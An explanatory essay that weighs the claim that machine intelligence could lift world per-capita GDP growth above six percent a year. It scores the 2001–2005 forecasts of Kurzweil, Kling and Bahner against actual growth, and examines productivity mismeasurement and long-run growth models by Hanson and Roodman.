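# Could machine intelligence raise world per-capita GDP growth above six percent a year?

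## What the six percent claim says

The six percent claim is that machine intelligence will raise growth in world per-capita GDP above six percent a year and keep the average there for at least ten years. Per-capita GDP is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, divided by its population and adjusted for inflation. Economists use it as a rough measure of income per person. World per-capita GDP has grown a little under two percent a year since 1960. The claim grew out of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's projections of computing power, but the growth figures came from people who drew on his work in the early 2000s, chiefly the economist Arnold Kling and the commentator Mark Bahner.

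### Terms of the test

The claim is that real world per-capita GDP will grow by an average of more than six percent a year over ten consecutive years, beginning within one to three decades of the forecast. These details make the claim checkable, whereas a forecast of "much faster growth" would be consistent with almost any data. Because GDP is adjusted for inflation and divided by population, inflation and population growth don't count toward the target. Average income must end the decade at more than 1.79 times its starting level (1.06 to the tenth power). For a forecast made in 2004, the decade must begin by 2034, so the outcome will be known by 2044 at the latest.

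The claim covers ten years rather than one because a single year's growth can be a rebound from a recession. World per-capita GDP rose by 5.5 percent in 2021, the fastest rise in the World Bank figures since 1960 that appear in StatisticsTimes' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). But the pandemic had cut it by 3.9 percent in 2020, so the gain over the two years was only 1.5 percent. In the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, growth was back to about 2.5 percent in 2022 and 1.9 percent in 2024. The 2021 rise came from shops and factories reopening rather than from new ways of running them, so even a rebound of seven percent would have been little evidence of a lasting increase in growth.

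*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, draws the same distinction for American growth. Between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021. The essay attributes the growth in both years to ordinary fluctuations.

A ten-year average can also overstate growth if it starts at the bottom of a slump. Starting from the 2020 level instead of the 2019 level would add about 0.4 of a percentage point a year, so a fair test starts from a normal year. The highest ten-year average in the World Bank series was about 3.2 percent, from 1963 to 1973.

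### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, and after *n* years it is (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting size. Over many years, modest differences in *g* therefore lead to very large differences in size.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
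| 6% | 12 years | 1.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 6.9% | 10 years | 1.9 times | 7.4 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 2,600 times |

Ten years of six percent growth would raise per-capita GDP about as much as thirty years of two percent growth. World per-capita GDP was about $11,900 in 2024, at 2015 prices. Thirty years at two percent would raise it to about $21,500, and thirty years at six percent to about $68,000, roughly the current US level.

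The 6.9 percent row restates the six percent claim for gross world product, the GDP of all countries added together. Total output equals output per person times the number of people, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the other two. World population grew 0.8 to 1.0 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, according to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*. Adding about 0.9 percent population growth to six percent per-capita growth gives total growth of about 6.9 percent.

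The 30 percent row describes a much stronger prediction. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked about it in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines "explosive growth" as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. One of Davidson's yardsticks is the electrification of factories and homes, which took Britain and the United States about seventy years, from 1880 to 1950. If the world economy moved ten times as fast as it does now, the same change would take seven years. At the pace of the six percent claim, it would take about thirty years.

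Davidson also describes a "standard story" among forecasters, which ranges from a marked slowdown to growth of perhaps four percent a year. Six percent falls in the wide gap between that story and explosive growth, and many arguments about AI and growth address only higher or lower rates. Showing that 30 percent growth is absurd does not rule out six percent. An economist who thinks AI will add one percentage point to growth, which would be historic, still rejects the six percent claim.

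### Frontier growth, catch-up growth and local prices

Economies grow in two ways. A country with the best available technology can get richer only as someone invents something better. This is called frontier growth, and Davidson puts it at about two percent a year per person since 1900. A poorer country can grow much faster by importing machines that others perfected decades ago, which is called catch-up growth.

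Single countries have therefore passed six percent many times. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, counted 28 episodes of per-capita growth above that rate. Their method excluded episodes shorter than eight years, yet the median still lasted only nine. Growth then typically fell to about two percent. The long exceptions were in economies catching up with richer ones: Taiwan for 32 years, South Korea for 29, and China for 33 up to 2010, when the data end.

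Catch-up by poorer countries could speed up world growth without machine intelligence, but probably not to six percent per person. A reader of Econlib (2004), the economics website where Kling blogged, suggested that China could grow fast simply by adopting what already existed, so world growth might speed up even if rich countries did not. Pritchett and Summers considered a case in which China kept up per-capita growth of 9.7 percent and India 6.0 percent for twenty years after 2013, while output in the rest of the world grew at 2 percent. Gross world product would then grow by 3.5 percent a year in the first decade and about 4.5 percent in the second, well short of 6.9 percent. With the slowdowns that history suggests, the figures drop to 2.5 and 2.3 percent.

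So catch-up growth alone probably cannot push world growth above six percent, but it can make the claim look better supported than it is. Because the claim is that machine intelligence would cause the growth, the place to look for evidence is growth in the richest economies. If the world grew at six percent while those economies still grew at two, poor countries would have done very well, but it would be weak evidence that machine intelligence was the cause.

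Measured world growth also depends on how one adds up countries' output. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in a rich city and $5 in a poor one. At market exchange rates, the poor city's haircut counts for a sixth as much output, though the service is the same. Purchasing power parity corrects for such differences in local prices, which gives poorer countries more weight. If a poor country grows at 8 percent and a rich one at 2 percent, their combined growth is 3.2 percent when the poor country has a fifth of total output and 4.4 percent when it has two fifths. In the World Bank data, world per-capita growth in 2024 was 1.9 percent at market exchange rates and 2.3 percent at purchasing power parity. A difference of that size could decide whether the claim holds if growth is close to six percent, so a bet on it should specify the measure in advance.

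### How economists turn inputs into output

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labour and technology used. A common textbook version is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (ovens, in a bakery), *L* is labour (bakers) and *A* stands for technology. Double the ovens and the bakers together and the bakery makes twice as much bread. Double only the ovens and it makes about 26 percent more, because the bakers cannot tend them all. A second doubling adds another 26 percent but costs twice as many new ovens. Economists call this diminishing returns.

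The term *A* is total factor productivity, the part of output that the measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists calculate its growth by subtraction. If output grows by 3 percent while capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, then under the formula capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, and the remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. That remainder can reflect errors in measuring capital as well as better production methods.

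In a comment on a post by the economist Robin Hanson, Bahner proposed counting machines as labour by adding the "population" of computer brains to the workforce in the Solow-Swan model, the standard growth model built on such a formula. With capital and technology held fixed, thirteen machine workers for every human one would raise output almost sixfold, about as much as thirty years of six percent growth. If investment in capital kept pace with the new workers, fewer than five machine workers per human would be enough.

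That result assumes that a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a person. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Take an economy that gives machine work and human work equal weight, and multiply the machine work by 100 while human work stays the same. In the usual formula, output rises thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. At 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding more machines can never push it past double, because the fixed amount of human work limits it. Output has such a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below one.

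### The argument in six premises

Kling (2005) argues in *Kurzweilomics* that if the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. This leaves out some of the steps needed to get from technology to growth.

1. Computing power keeps growing at something like its past pace.
2. The machines' total capacity, in brain-equivalents, comes to exceed the human population. (One brain-equivalent is the computing power that matches a single human brain.)
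3. Software makes the machines able to do human work.
4. The machines add to output and to research as extra people would.
5. The gains spread across the world.
6. GDP records them.

The claim is least vulnerable to objections about hardware. In an earlier discussion at Econlib (2004), one reader pointed to Rock's law, that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If that cost stops progress, premise 1 fails. The count of brain-equivalents in premise 2 depends on an estimate of how much a brain computes, and that estimate could be far off. But if capacity doubles every two years, a tenfold error delays the crossing by less than seven years, and a thousandfold error delays it by about twenty, which is most of the claim's window. Better software can also get more work from the same chips, so the conclusion could come true even if one of these two premises did not.

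Premise 3 cannot be relaxed in the same way. Another reader in the same Econlib discussion argued that computing power, like any other input, meets diminishing returns, since running office software twice as fast does not let a firm halve its staff. Davidson makes the point more clearly in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). A billion new laptops would help many workers, but after ten billion, another billion would do almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them. Davidson then adds AI systems that can do any work a person could do with a laptop, which removes the shortage of users. The objection therefore holds for laptops without such AI, but whether it holds for AI depends on whether the software can really do that work.

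Even if it can, premise 4 still faces probably the hardest objection. Some tasks may stay slow or costly and limit total output however cheap the rest becomes. Economists call these bottleneck tasks. Light is the best illustration of the problem. A third Econlib reader cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the real price of artificial light had fallen a thousandfold in two centuries. Households came to use more than a hundred times as much of it, yet its share of their spending fell from perhaps 4 percent to under 1 percent, and the wider economy saw no lighting-led boom. Bahner replied that computers are different because they think. That is a good answer to the comparison with lamps, but thinking could also become cheap and plentiful while something else stayed scarce. Davidson's candidates for bottlenecks include mining and moving raw materials, and experiments that take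 a long time to run. New ideas may also get harder to find, which would weaken the research half of the premise. Davidson notes that many growth models predict a large acceleration once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above one, so much of the dispute over premise 4 is about that number.

Slow adoption, regulation and a deliberate choice to grow more slowly all bear on premise 5. If only one country had the machines, and it produced a quarter of world output, it would have to grow by 18 percent a year to bring the world average to six percent while everyone else kept growing at two percent.

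The objection to premise 6 comes from Kurzweil, who has argued that GDP misses most of what computers now provide. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid about $3.1 million for a computer in 1963, all of which counted toward GDP. A smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars. Kurzweil also cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in American revenue in 2015 but gave its users about $230 billion in benefits, with their time valued at the minimum wage. FAI doubts that academic or government economists take this method seriously. Even if Kurzweil is right, the six percent claim is about measured GDP, so benefits that GDP misses can't make it true.

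## The forecasts of 2001 to 2005 and what happened

Between 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil, Kling and Bahner made growth forecasts with specific dates. Many of these forecasts have now come due, and all of those were wrong, most by a wide margin. Computing power fell somewhat short of Kurzweil's projections, but the larger error was in predicting how much growth computing power would produce.

### The law of accelerating returns

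The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's theory that technology improves at an ever-increasing rate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) bases the theory on two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each generation speeds up the next. As computers get more useful for their price, people also spend more on developing them. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil argues that another method has always taken over, as when vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors later replaced vacuum tubes.

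The essay includes a simple model. Let *W* be knowledge of how to build computers, *V* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *N* yearly spending on computing. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, *N* × *V*. Therefore

*dW/dt* = *k* × *N* × *W*

where *k* is a constant. If spending stays flat, knowledge and computing power grow by a fixed percentage each year. If spending also grows exponentially, the percentage itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth. Some stronger feedback loops would make knowledge infinite at a finite date, but in the *Singularity is Near Appendix* Kurzweil finds that hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

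To match the record of twentieth-century machines, Kurzweil uses this curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, computing power per dollar doubled about every four years in 1900 and every 1.2 years in 2000. By 2023 it would double in under a year, and $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second, roughly Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain.

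These equations describe how knowledge of computers produces better computers. They don't include GDP, so a growth forecast requires a further assumption about what those computers do for the rest of the economy.

### The growth forecasts

Kurzweil made two such forecasts in the 2001 essay. The first was that the US economy could grow faster than 3.5 percent a year, which Kurzweil said the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) treated as the fastest safe rate. FAI bases its test of Kurzweil on this passage and reports that later reprints left it out, though the copy on a website of Kurzweil's writings still has it. The second, much bolder forecast was that "the underlying rate of growth will continue to double approximately every decade" despite recessions, which would probably be shallow and short.

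The evidence for this was the boom of the late 1990s. By Kurzweil's figures, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and 2.4 percent a year after that. In one quarter of 2000 it grew at 5.3 percent. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) was more cautious about numbers and said only that growth would "greatly outstrip" the 1.7 percent a year in the projections then used to plan US pensions up to 2042.

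In October 2005, Kling gave figures for productivity growth that doubles each decade. If productivity had grown 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent a year in the decade to 2025. Ten years at 7 percent would multiply output by 1.97, and ten more at 14 percent would multiply it by another 3.71, for a total of 7.3 times. Average income would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000 at constant prices. Kling expected such growth to make the US national debt look trivial by 2040.

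Kling was working out what Kurzweil's theory implied, and said in the same essay that he was sceptical about artificial intelligence. In an earlier piece, he had doubted the theory itself, because people might not be able to absorb new technology ever faster. Kling's own forecast, given at Econlib in October 2004, was that growth in world per-capita GDP would reach ten percent a year around the middle of the century.

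Bahner also forecast world per-capita GDP. An early version, reported by Econlib (2004) that January, had it rising from $6,500 in 2000 to $100,000 in 2070, or about 4 percent a year. By October Bahner was more optimistic. When an Econlib reader complained that extrapolating growth was unscientific because nobody could prove it wrong, Bahner replied with figures for each decade: 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2010, 5 percent from 2010 to 2020, 7 percent from 2020 to 2030, and at least 10 percent after that. A straight-line extrapolation of past growth gave a lower figure, and Bahner based the difference on Kurzweil's computing projections. If growth didn't follow this path, Bahner wrote, "I'll readily admit my model was wrong."

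### How the forecasts scored

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001: US GDP growth | Above 3.5% a year | About 2.2% a year, 2001–2024 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001: underlying US growth rate | Doubles about every decade | Productivity growth fell from 2.8% (1995–2004) to 1.3% (2005–2015) | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: US growth to 2042 | Far above 1.7% a year | GDP growth of about 2.0% a year, 2005–2024 | Not yet due |
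| Kling, 2005: US productivity, decade to 2015 | 7% a year | 1.3% a year | Wrong |
| Kling, 2005: US productivity, decade to 2025 | 14% a year | 2.1% a year, 2017–2025 | Wrong |
| Kling, 2005: US output per person in 2025 | More than 7 times the 2005 level | About 1.3 times by 2024 | Wrong |
| Bahner, 2004: world per-capita GDP, 2000–2010 | 3% a year | About 1.7% a year | Wrong |
| Bahner, 2004: the same, 2010–2020 | 5% a year | About 1.3% a year (1.8% up to 2019) | Wrong |
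| Bahner, 2004: the same, 2020–2030 | 7% a year | 3.0% a year, 2020–2024 | Far behind |
| Bahner, 2004: the same, after 2030 | At least 10% a year | – | Not yet due |
| Kling, 2004: world per-capita growth around 2050 | 10% a year | – | Not yet due |

The productivity figures up to 2015 come from Syverson (2016), *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. The later productivity figure comes from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, an official index on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The index stood at 100 in 2017 and 118.4 in 2025. The world figures use the World Bank series at constant prices, and the US GDP figures use Bureau of Economic Analysis data at 2017 prices.

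FAI compares US output per person of about $44,000 in 2005 with about $70,000 today, which would be a rise of 59 percent. But FAI labels the 2005 figure as 2009 dollars, while the recent one matches the official series in 2017 dollars. In 2017 dollars throughout, output per person rose 27 percent, from about $54,000 in 2005 to about $68,500 in 2024. Kling's scenario fails on either calculation, but mixing the prices makes growth look roughly twice as large as it was.

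Kling started from productivity growth of 3.5 percent a year, but growth in 1995–2004 averaged 2.8 percent. Doubling from 2.8 percent would still have given a fivefold rise by 2025, so correcting the starting point would not have made the forecast accurate. The bigger mistake was to treat a temporary boom as the start of an acceleration. Growth halved in the following decade, when Kling expected it to double. In Syverson's figures, productivity had grown 2.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.6 percent from 1974 to 1994, so the boom had only returned growth to its postwar pace.

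The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, and growth did not reach 3.5 percent in any of those years. This makes it hard to defend Kurzweil's 3.5 percent figure as a claim about what the economy could do if the Federal Reserve let it. The forecast of mild recessions also failed, because the recession that began at the end of 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s.

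Bahner's forecast for the first decade came closest, and it comes slightly closer if output is measured at purchasing power parity, which gives poorer countries more weight. RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* reproduces a chart on that measure, in which output per person rises from just above $11,000 in 1994 to about $21,000 in 2024. That is about 2.2 percent a year, still short of the 3 percent forecast. The 5 percent forecast was never close. According to Statistics Times' *World GDP per capita* (2025), growth has passed 4 percent in only three years. For the current decade, the table's 3.0 percent is misleadingly high because it is measured from the pandemic low. Growth from 2019 to 2024 was about 1.6 percent a year. To average 7 percent for 2020–2030, the world would have to grow by nearly 10 percent a year for the six years after 2024.

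### Which part of the argument failed

The computing forecast did miss. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that in 2023, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundred times less computing than the projected 10^16 calculations per second. On a curve this steep, that is a fairly small error. Kurzweil's formula reaches the actual level, about 10^14, in late 2016, so computing was about seven years behind schedule. If the formula's value for 2000 is right, computing per dollar had still improved roughly 40,000-fold by 2023, doubling about every year and a half.

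The prediction that the doubling time would keep shrinking looks worse. The doubling time was supposed to fall from 1.2 years to 0.9, but the actual average was longer than either. Computing power grew exponentially, but without the predicted second exponential, which would have made the growth rate itself rise.

Shifting the growth forecasts by the seven years that computing slipped explains very little of their error. The shift would move Kling's 7 percent decade to about 2012–2022, when US productivity growth was below 2 percent. Growth rose to an average of 2.4 percent from 2023 to 2025, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, but that is still below the 1995–2004 average and far below 7 percent.

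Most of the error seems to lie in the remaining step, from computing to growth. Computing power per dollar rose tens of thousands of times while output per hour rose by less than half. The relationship between the two is not the proportional one that Kling took from Kurzweil, in which doubling the rate of innovation doubles the rate of productivity growth.

In the discussion of Kling's essay at Econlib (2005), Barkley Rosser pointed out that patenting had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had changed only slightly. If each new innovation adds less than the last, innovation can speed up without growth speeding up. Curt Gardner noted that oil, housing and basic medical care had not become cheaper the way computers had.

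Some technologies also stop improving because few people will pay for further improvements. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of passenger aircraft. Engineers could probably build something faster than Concorde, but airlines would have no market for it. Transport has become much safer, but it has not become much faster in four decades, which is a problem for a law meant to cover all technology. People can also use better computers for leisure. FAI cites research by Aguiar and colleagues (2021) suggesting that improvements in video games led young men to work less. If so, some advances in computing may have reduced measured output.

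As with Davidson's billions of laptops, these objections apply mainly to tools that people operate. Few computers could do the operators' jobs in the period the forecasts covered.

### Does GDP miss the gains?

Kurzweil's explanation is that GDP misses most of what computers now provide. In the 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as FAI quotes it, Kurzweil accepts that measured productivity growth slowed but holds that the gains are real. Besides the Facebook estimate, Kurzweil cites a 2019 survey in which American internet users spent about two hours a day on social media. Valued at the minimum wage, as in the Facebook estimate, that time gives benefits of more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue in GDP.

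Part of this is right. The economist John Cochrane, no follower of Kurzweil, makes a similar complaint in *Gordon on Growth* (2016). He writes that GDP is good at measuring steel per worker but much worse at measuring information, health and longer lives. He suspects that as more good things become free, economists will have to estimate what people gain from goods beyond what they pay for them.

But the missing amount is too small. Even if Kurzweil's $1 trillion is right and all of it appeared after 2004, it equals about 5 percent of US GDP in 2019. Spread over fifteen years, it would have added about 0.3 of a percentage point a year, raising productivity growth from 1.3 percent to 1.6 percent, compared with the 7 percent that Kling's scenario needed.

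Kurzweil also had an older argument, that official statistics understated improvements in the quality of ordinary goods. Economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils had estimated that these improvements raised the value of existing products by 1.5 percent a year, while official price statistics allowed for only 0.5 percent. Correcting this would add about one percentage point to annual growth. However, their estimate covered the twenty years before Kurzweil wrote, and mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if it gets rapidly worse. If the same error affects every decade, correcting it raises the figures for the 1990s boom as well as for the years after it, and the slowdown remains.

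Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated that if US productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it did in the previous decade, GDP in 2016 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person. He tested in four ways whether official statistics had missed that output.

- **Other countries.** If uncounted digital goods explained the slowdown, countries that make or use more digital technology should show a bigger one. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had no relation to how digital they were.
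- **The value of free services.** Syverson compared the missing output with existing estimates of what consumers gain from the internet. Even the largest, which counted the value of people's time online as Kurzweil does, came to only about a third of it.
- **The industries concerned.** For mismeasurement to explain even a modest share of the gap, true growth in the industries that make and service digital technology would have to have been several times the measured rate.
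- **Incomes.** Firms pay workers to make services that they then give away, so national income could exceed measured spending on output. The two had indeed diverged in that direction, but the gap opened before the slowdown, and it came from unusually high profits rather than from wages.

By 2018 the missing amount had grown to about $4 trillion, or $12,000 per person, according to a Syverson interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018). Other economists reached the same conclusion with different methods and data, and *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2017) lists three more such studies.

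Syverson asked only whether mismeasurement could hide the difference between 2.8 and 1.3 percent growth. US output per hour rose roughly 1.4-fold between 2005 and 2025, against the 7.3-fold that Kling calculated. For mismeasurement to explain that much larger gap, statisticians would have to be missing more than $100 trillion of output a year, in an economy with a measured GDP of about $30 trillion.

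Kling expected growth to pay off the national debt, but FAI adds that governments cannot tax benefits that never pass through a market. If the gains from computing mostly take the form of free services, people may be better off than GDP suggests while the debt stays as hard to repay as before.

### What a missed date says about later ones

The record is strong evidence against forecasting a steady acceleration in income from a steady acceleration in technology. Forecasts made this way clearly predicted that growth would speed up in the 2000s and 2010s, but it slowed. Anyone who now shifts the same curve twenty years later needs to explain why it should fit the 2030s when it did not fit the 2010s.

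It counts much less against the idea that growth will jump once machines can do most human work. Another reader in the 2004 Econlib discussion, Dez Akin, argued that AI with human abilities would arrive within fifty years, that the supply of labour would then depend only on investment, and that growth would be perhaps 40 percent a year. That argument did not imply fast growth in 2010. Bahner's forecast mixed the two ideas. Its 10 percent for the 2030s rested largely on computers overtaking the human mind, but its 3 and 5 percent for earlier decades required growth to speed up well before that happened.

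How much a failed forecast should lower confidence in later growth depends on the reasoning behind the forecast. Suppose that in 2004 someone gave a 10 percent chance that a decade of six percent growth would start in 2004–2014, 10 percent that it would start in 2014–2024, 10 percent that it would start in 2024–2034, and 70 percent that it would start in none of these periods. No such decade started in the first period. If we learn nothing else from this, the chance for each remaining period rises slightly, from 10 to 11 percent. But if the person's confidence came from believing that growth rates double every decade, the failure of growth rates to double should remove most of that confidence.

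*Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists four possible explanations for slow productivity growth at a time of optimism about technology. The optimism may be mistaken, or the statistics may miss the gains. The benefits may go to a few people while others waste effort fighting over them. Or the technology may be real but slow to raise productivity, because firms have to reorganise before they can use it well. Only the last explanation gives much reason to expect measured GDP to accelerate later, and even then nobody can infer the size of the eventual gain from the delay.

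The jump version is hard to test in advance. Kling asked readers at Econlib (2005) how anyone would know that much faster growth was coming until it had almost arrived. FAI offers a partial answer. It fitted a standard statistical model to US quarterly growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range in which 99 percent of future quarters should fall if nothing fundamental had changed. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would be well outside that range, but 5 percent would be inside it and so would not be evidence of a new era. The sample is short and includes the rebound of 2021, which probably makes the range too wide. Several 5 percent quarters in a row would also be stronger evidence than one.

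Some newer forecasts can be checked soon. FAI quotes Elon Musk as expecting double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about mid-2027, and triple-digit growth within about five years. FAI forecasts only modest improvement in output per person through 2035.

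## What long-run growth data suggest

Kurzweil and Kling reasoned from computing to income. Another method extrapolates from the record of past growth alone. Growth has clearly sped up over the long run, so it may do so again. The predicted size and timing of the next speedup depend heavily on the curve fitted to the record.

### Bahner's straight line

In an October 2004 Econlib post, Bahner used figures from the economic historian Brad De Long to ask what someone in 1900 would have forecast for twentieth-century growth. World per-capita GDP grew 0.18 percent a year from 1750 to 1800, 0.87 percent from 1800 to 1850 and 1.65 percent from 1850 to 1900. A straight line through those three rates implied average growth of 2.43 percent in the twentieth century, close to the actual 2.29 percent.

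Bahner then extended the line to 2100 and got 6.3 percent annual growth. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because Bahner added 3.1 percentage points, which is the rise over two centuries. The line rises by about 1.5 points a century and stood at 3.2 percent in 2000, so it reaches about 4.7 percent in 2100. Adding the actual growth rates of the twentieth century flattened the line, so that it reached only about 4 percent in 2100.

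De Long's figures also show faster growth than standard statistics. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that De Long added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Bahner's figure for 1800, $195 a person, is half the usual estimate of bare subsistence, so it almost certainly includes the adjustment. Without it, the line through both centuries reaches growth of roughly 2.8 percent in 2100.

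### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson reads history as a few long eras, or "growth modes", in which output doubles in a fixed time, with a jump in the growth rate between each mode and the next. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took De Long's estimates of total world output and replaced the oldest ones with figures reaching back to two million BC, giving 54 data points. His preferred version has three modes and allows fast or slow transitions between them. In this version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over.

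Each mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode brought a similar increase, world output would double about every two weeks. The date of a fourth mode is much less certain. Some of Hanson's methods gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and others gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson concluded that anyone who takes the model seriously should expect a dramatic change within a century.

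Hanson also checked what the method would have forecast from data up to 1900. A simpler version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the full arrival of industry forty years too late. Its formula also implies that total output should have been growing at about 5.7 percent a year in 2020. But in Roodman's data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year, and De Long's allowance for quality would close only part of the gap.

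In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson compared his model with archaeological evidence. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was established, with no sudden burst of creativity 50,000 years ago. Finds of early stone-tipped spears in South Africa and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan are consistent with this. They are evidence about how gradual past transitions were, but provide very little evidence about whether another is coming. One commenter complained that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction.

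### Roodman's ten thousand years

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve. The data run from 10,000 BC, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when gross world product was about $74 trillion. The core of the model is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is gross world product, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. The full model adds depreciation and random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can shift everything that follows.

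If *B* were zero, the growth rate would be constant. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so growth becomes 46 percent faster each time output doubles, and each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. If one doubling takes 30 years, the next takes about 20 and the one after that 14. The infinite series of doublings takes about 95 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. At a growth rate of *g*, the time left until that date is 1/(*B* × *g*) years.

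In the model in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the central path for world output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either side. Starting the data a million years ago moves the date to 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent observations are included. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that will start to matter, such as natural resources or the time new ideas take to spread. In a version where production used up natural resources, output soared and then collapsed. Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than it looks and could either explode again, most plausibly through AI, or crash.

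The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had made an earlier forecast of this kind in 1960. They fitted a similar curve to world population and projected, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman's model was already wrong when it was published. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* shows that its central forecast for 2020 was 7 percent growth, because it calculates growth from the size of the economy without considering its recent growth rate. When Davidson started the model from 3.5 percent growth, the recent world average, it reached 30 percent growth in about 2075 instead of 2043. Starting from 2 percent, the recent rate in rich countries, it reached 30 percent in about 2110.

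The table applies each curve's formula to the six percent claim, counting six percent per person as 6.9 percent for total output.

| Curve | Data | When growth reaches six percent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner's line, nineteenth century only | 1800–1900 | Late 2100s |
| Bahner's line, both centuries | 1800–2000 | 2260s |
| Hanson's three modes | 2 million BC–2000 | About 2060 |
| Hanson's modes with a fourth added | The same | Within a few years of the fourth mode's start |
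| Roodman's curve | 10,000 BC–2019 | By 2020 |
| Roodman's curve, restarted from 3.5% | The same | Late 2040s |
| Roodman's curve, restarted from 2% | The same | 2080s |

The data overlap heavily, so most of this spread comes from the choice of curve. The two accelerating curves also describe total output, whereas the six percent claim is about output per person. Until about 1800, total output grew mostly because population did. When Roodman fitted the same model to output per person, it failed badly, with its typical path reaching infinity before 6600 BC.

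### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for past acceleration in growth is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and extra output once fed more people. Ideas matter so much because any number of people can use one at the same time, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plough.

In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. People now have four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

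The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. In his post, Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which fertility fell even as output per person rose. He adds in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that capital and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating. The change came later for the world as a whole. The blogger Scott Alexander finds in his essay *1960* that the world economy's doubling time shrank for millennia until that year, then levelled off.

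A commenter on Davidson's post asked why growth has not risen in step with world population, which is several times what it was in 1880 and should produce far more ideas. Davidson answers that ideas get harder to find. Each further one percent improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so steady growth requires an ever-growing number of researchers. In models of this kind, growth gradually slows if population levels off, as most forecasters expect. Davidson trusts these models more than Roodman's curve unless something restores the loop, for instance AI systems that do research and can be bought in greater numbers as output grows.

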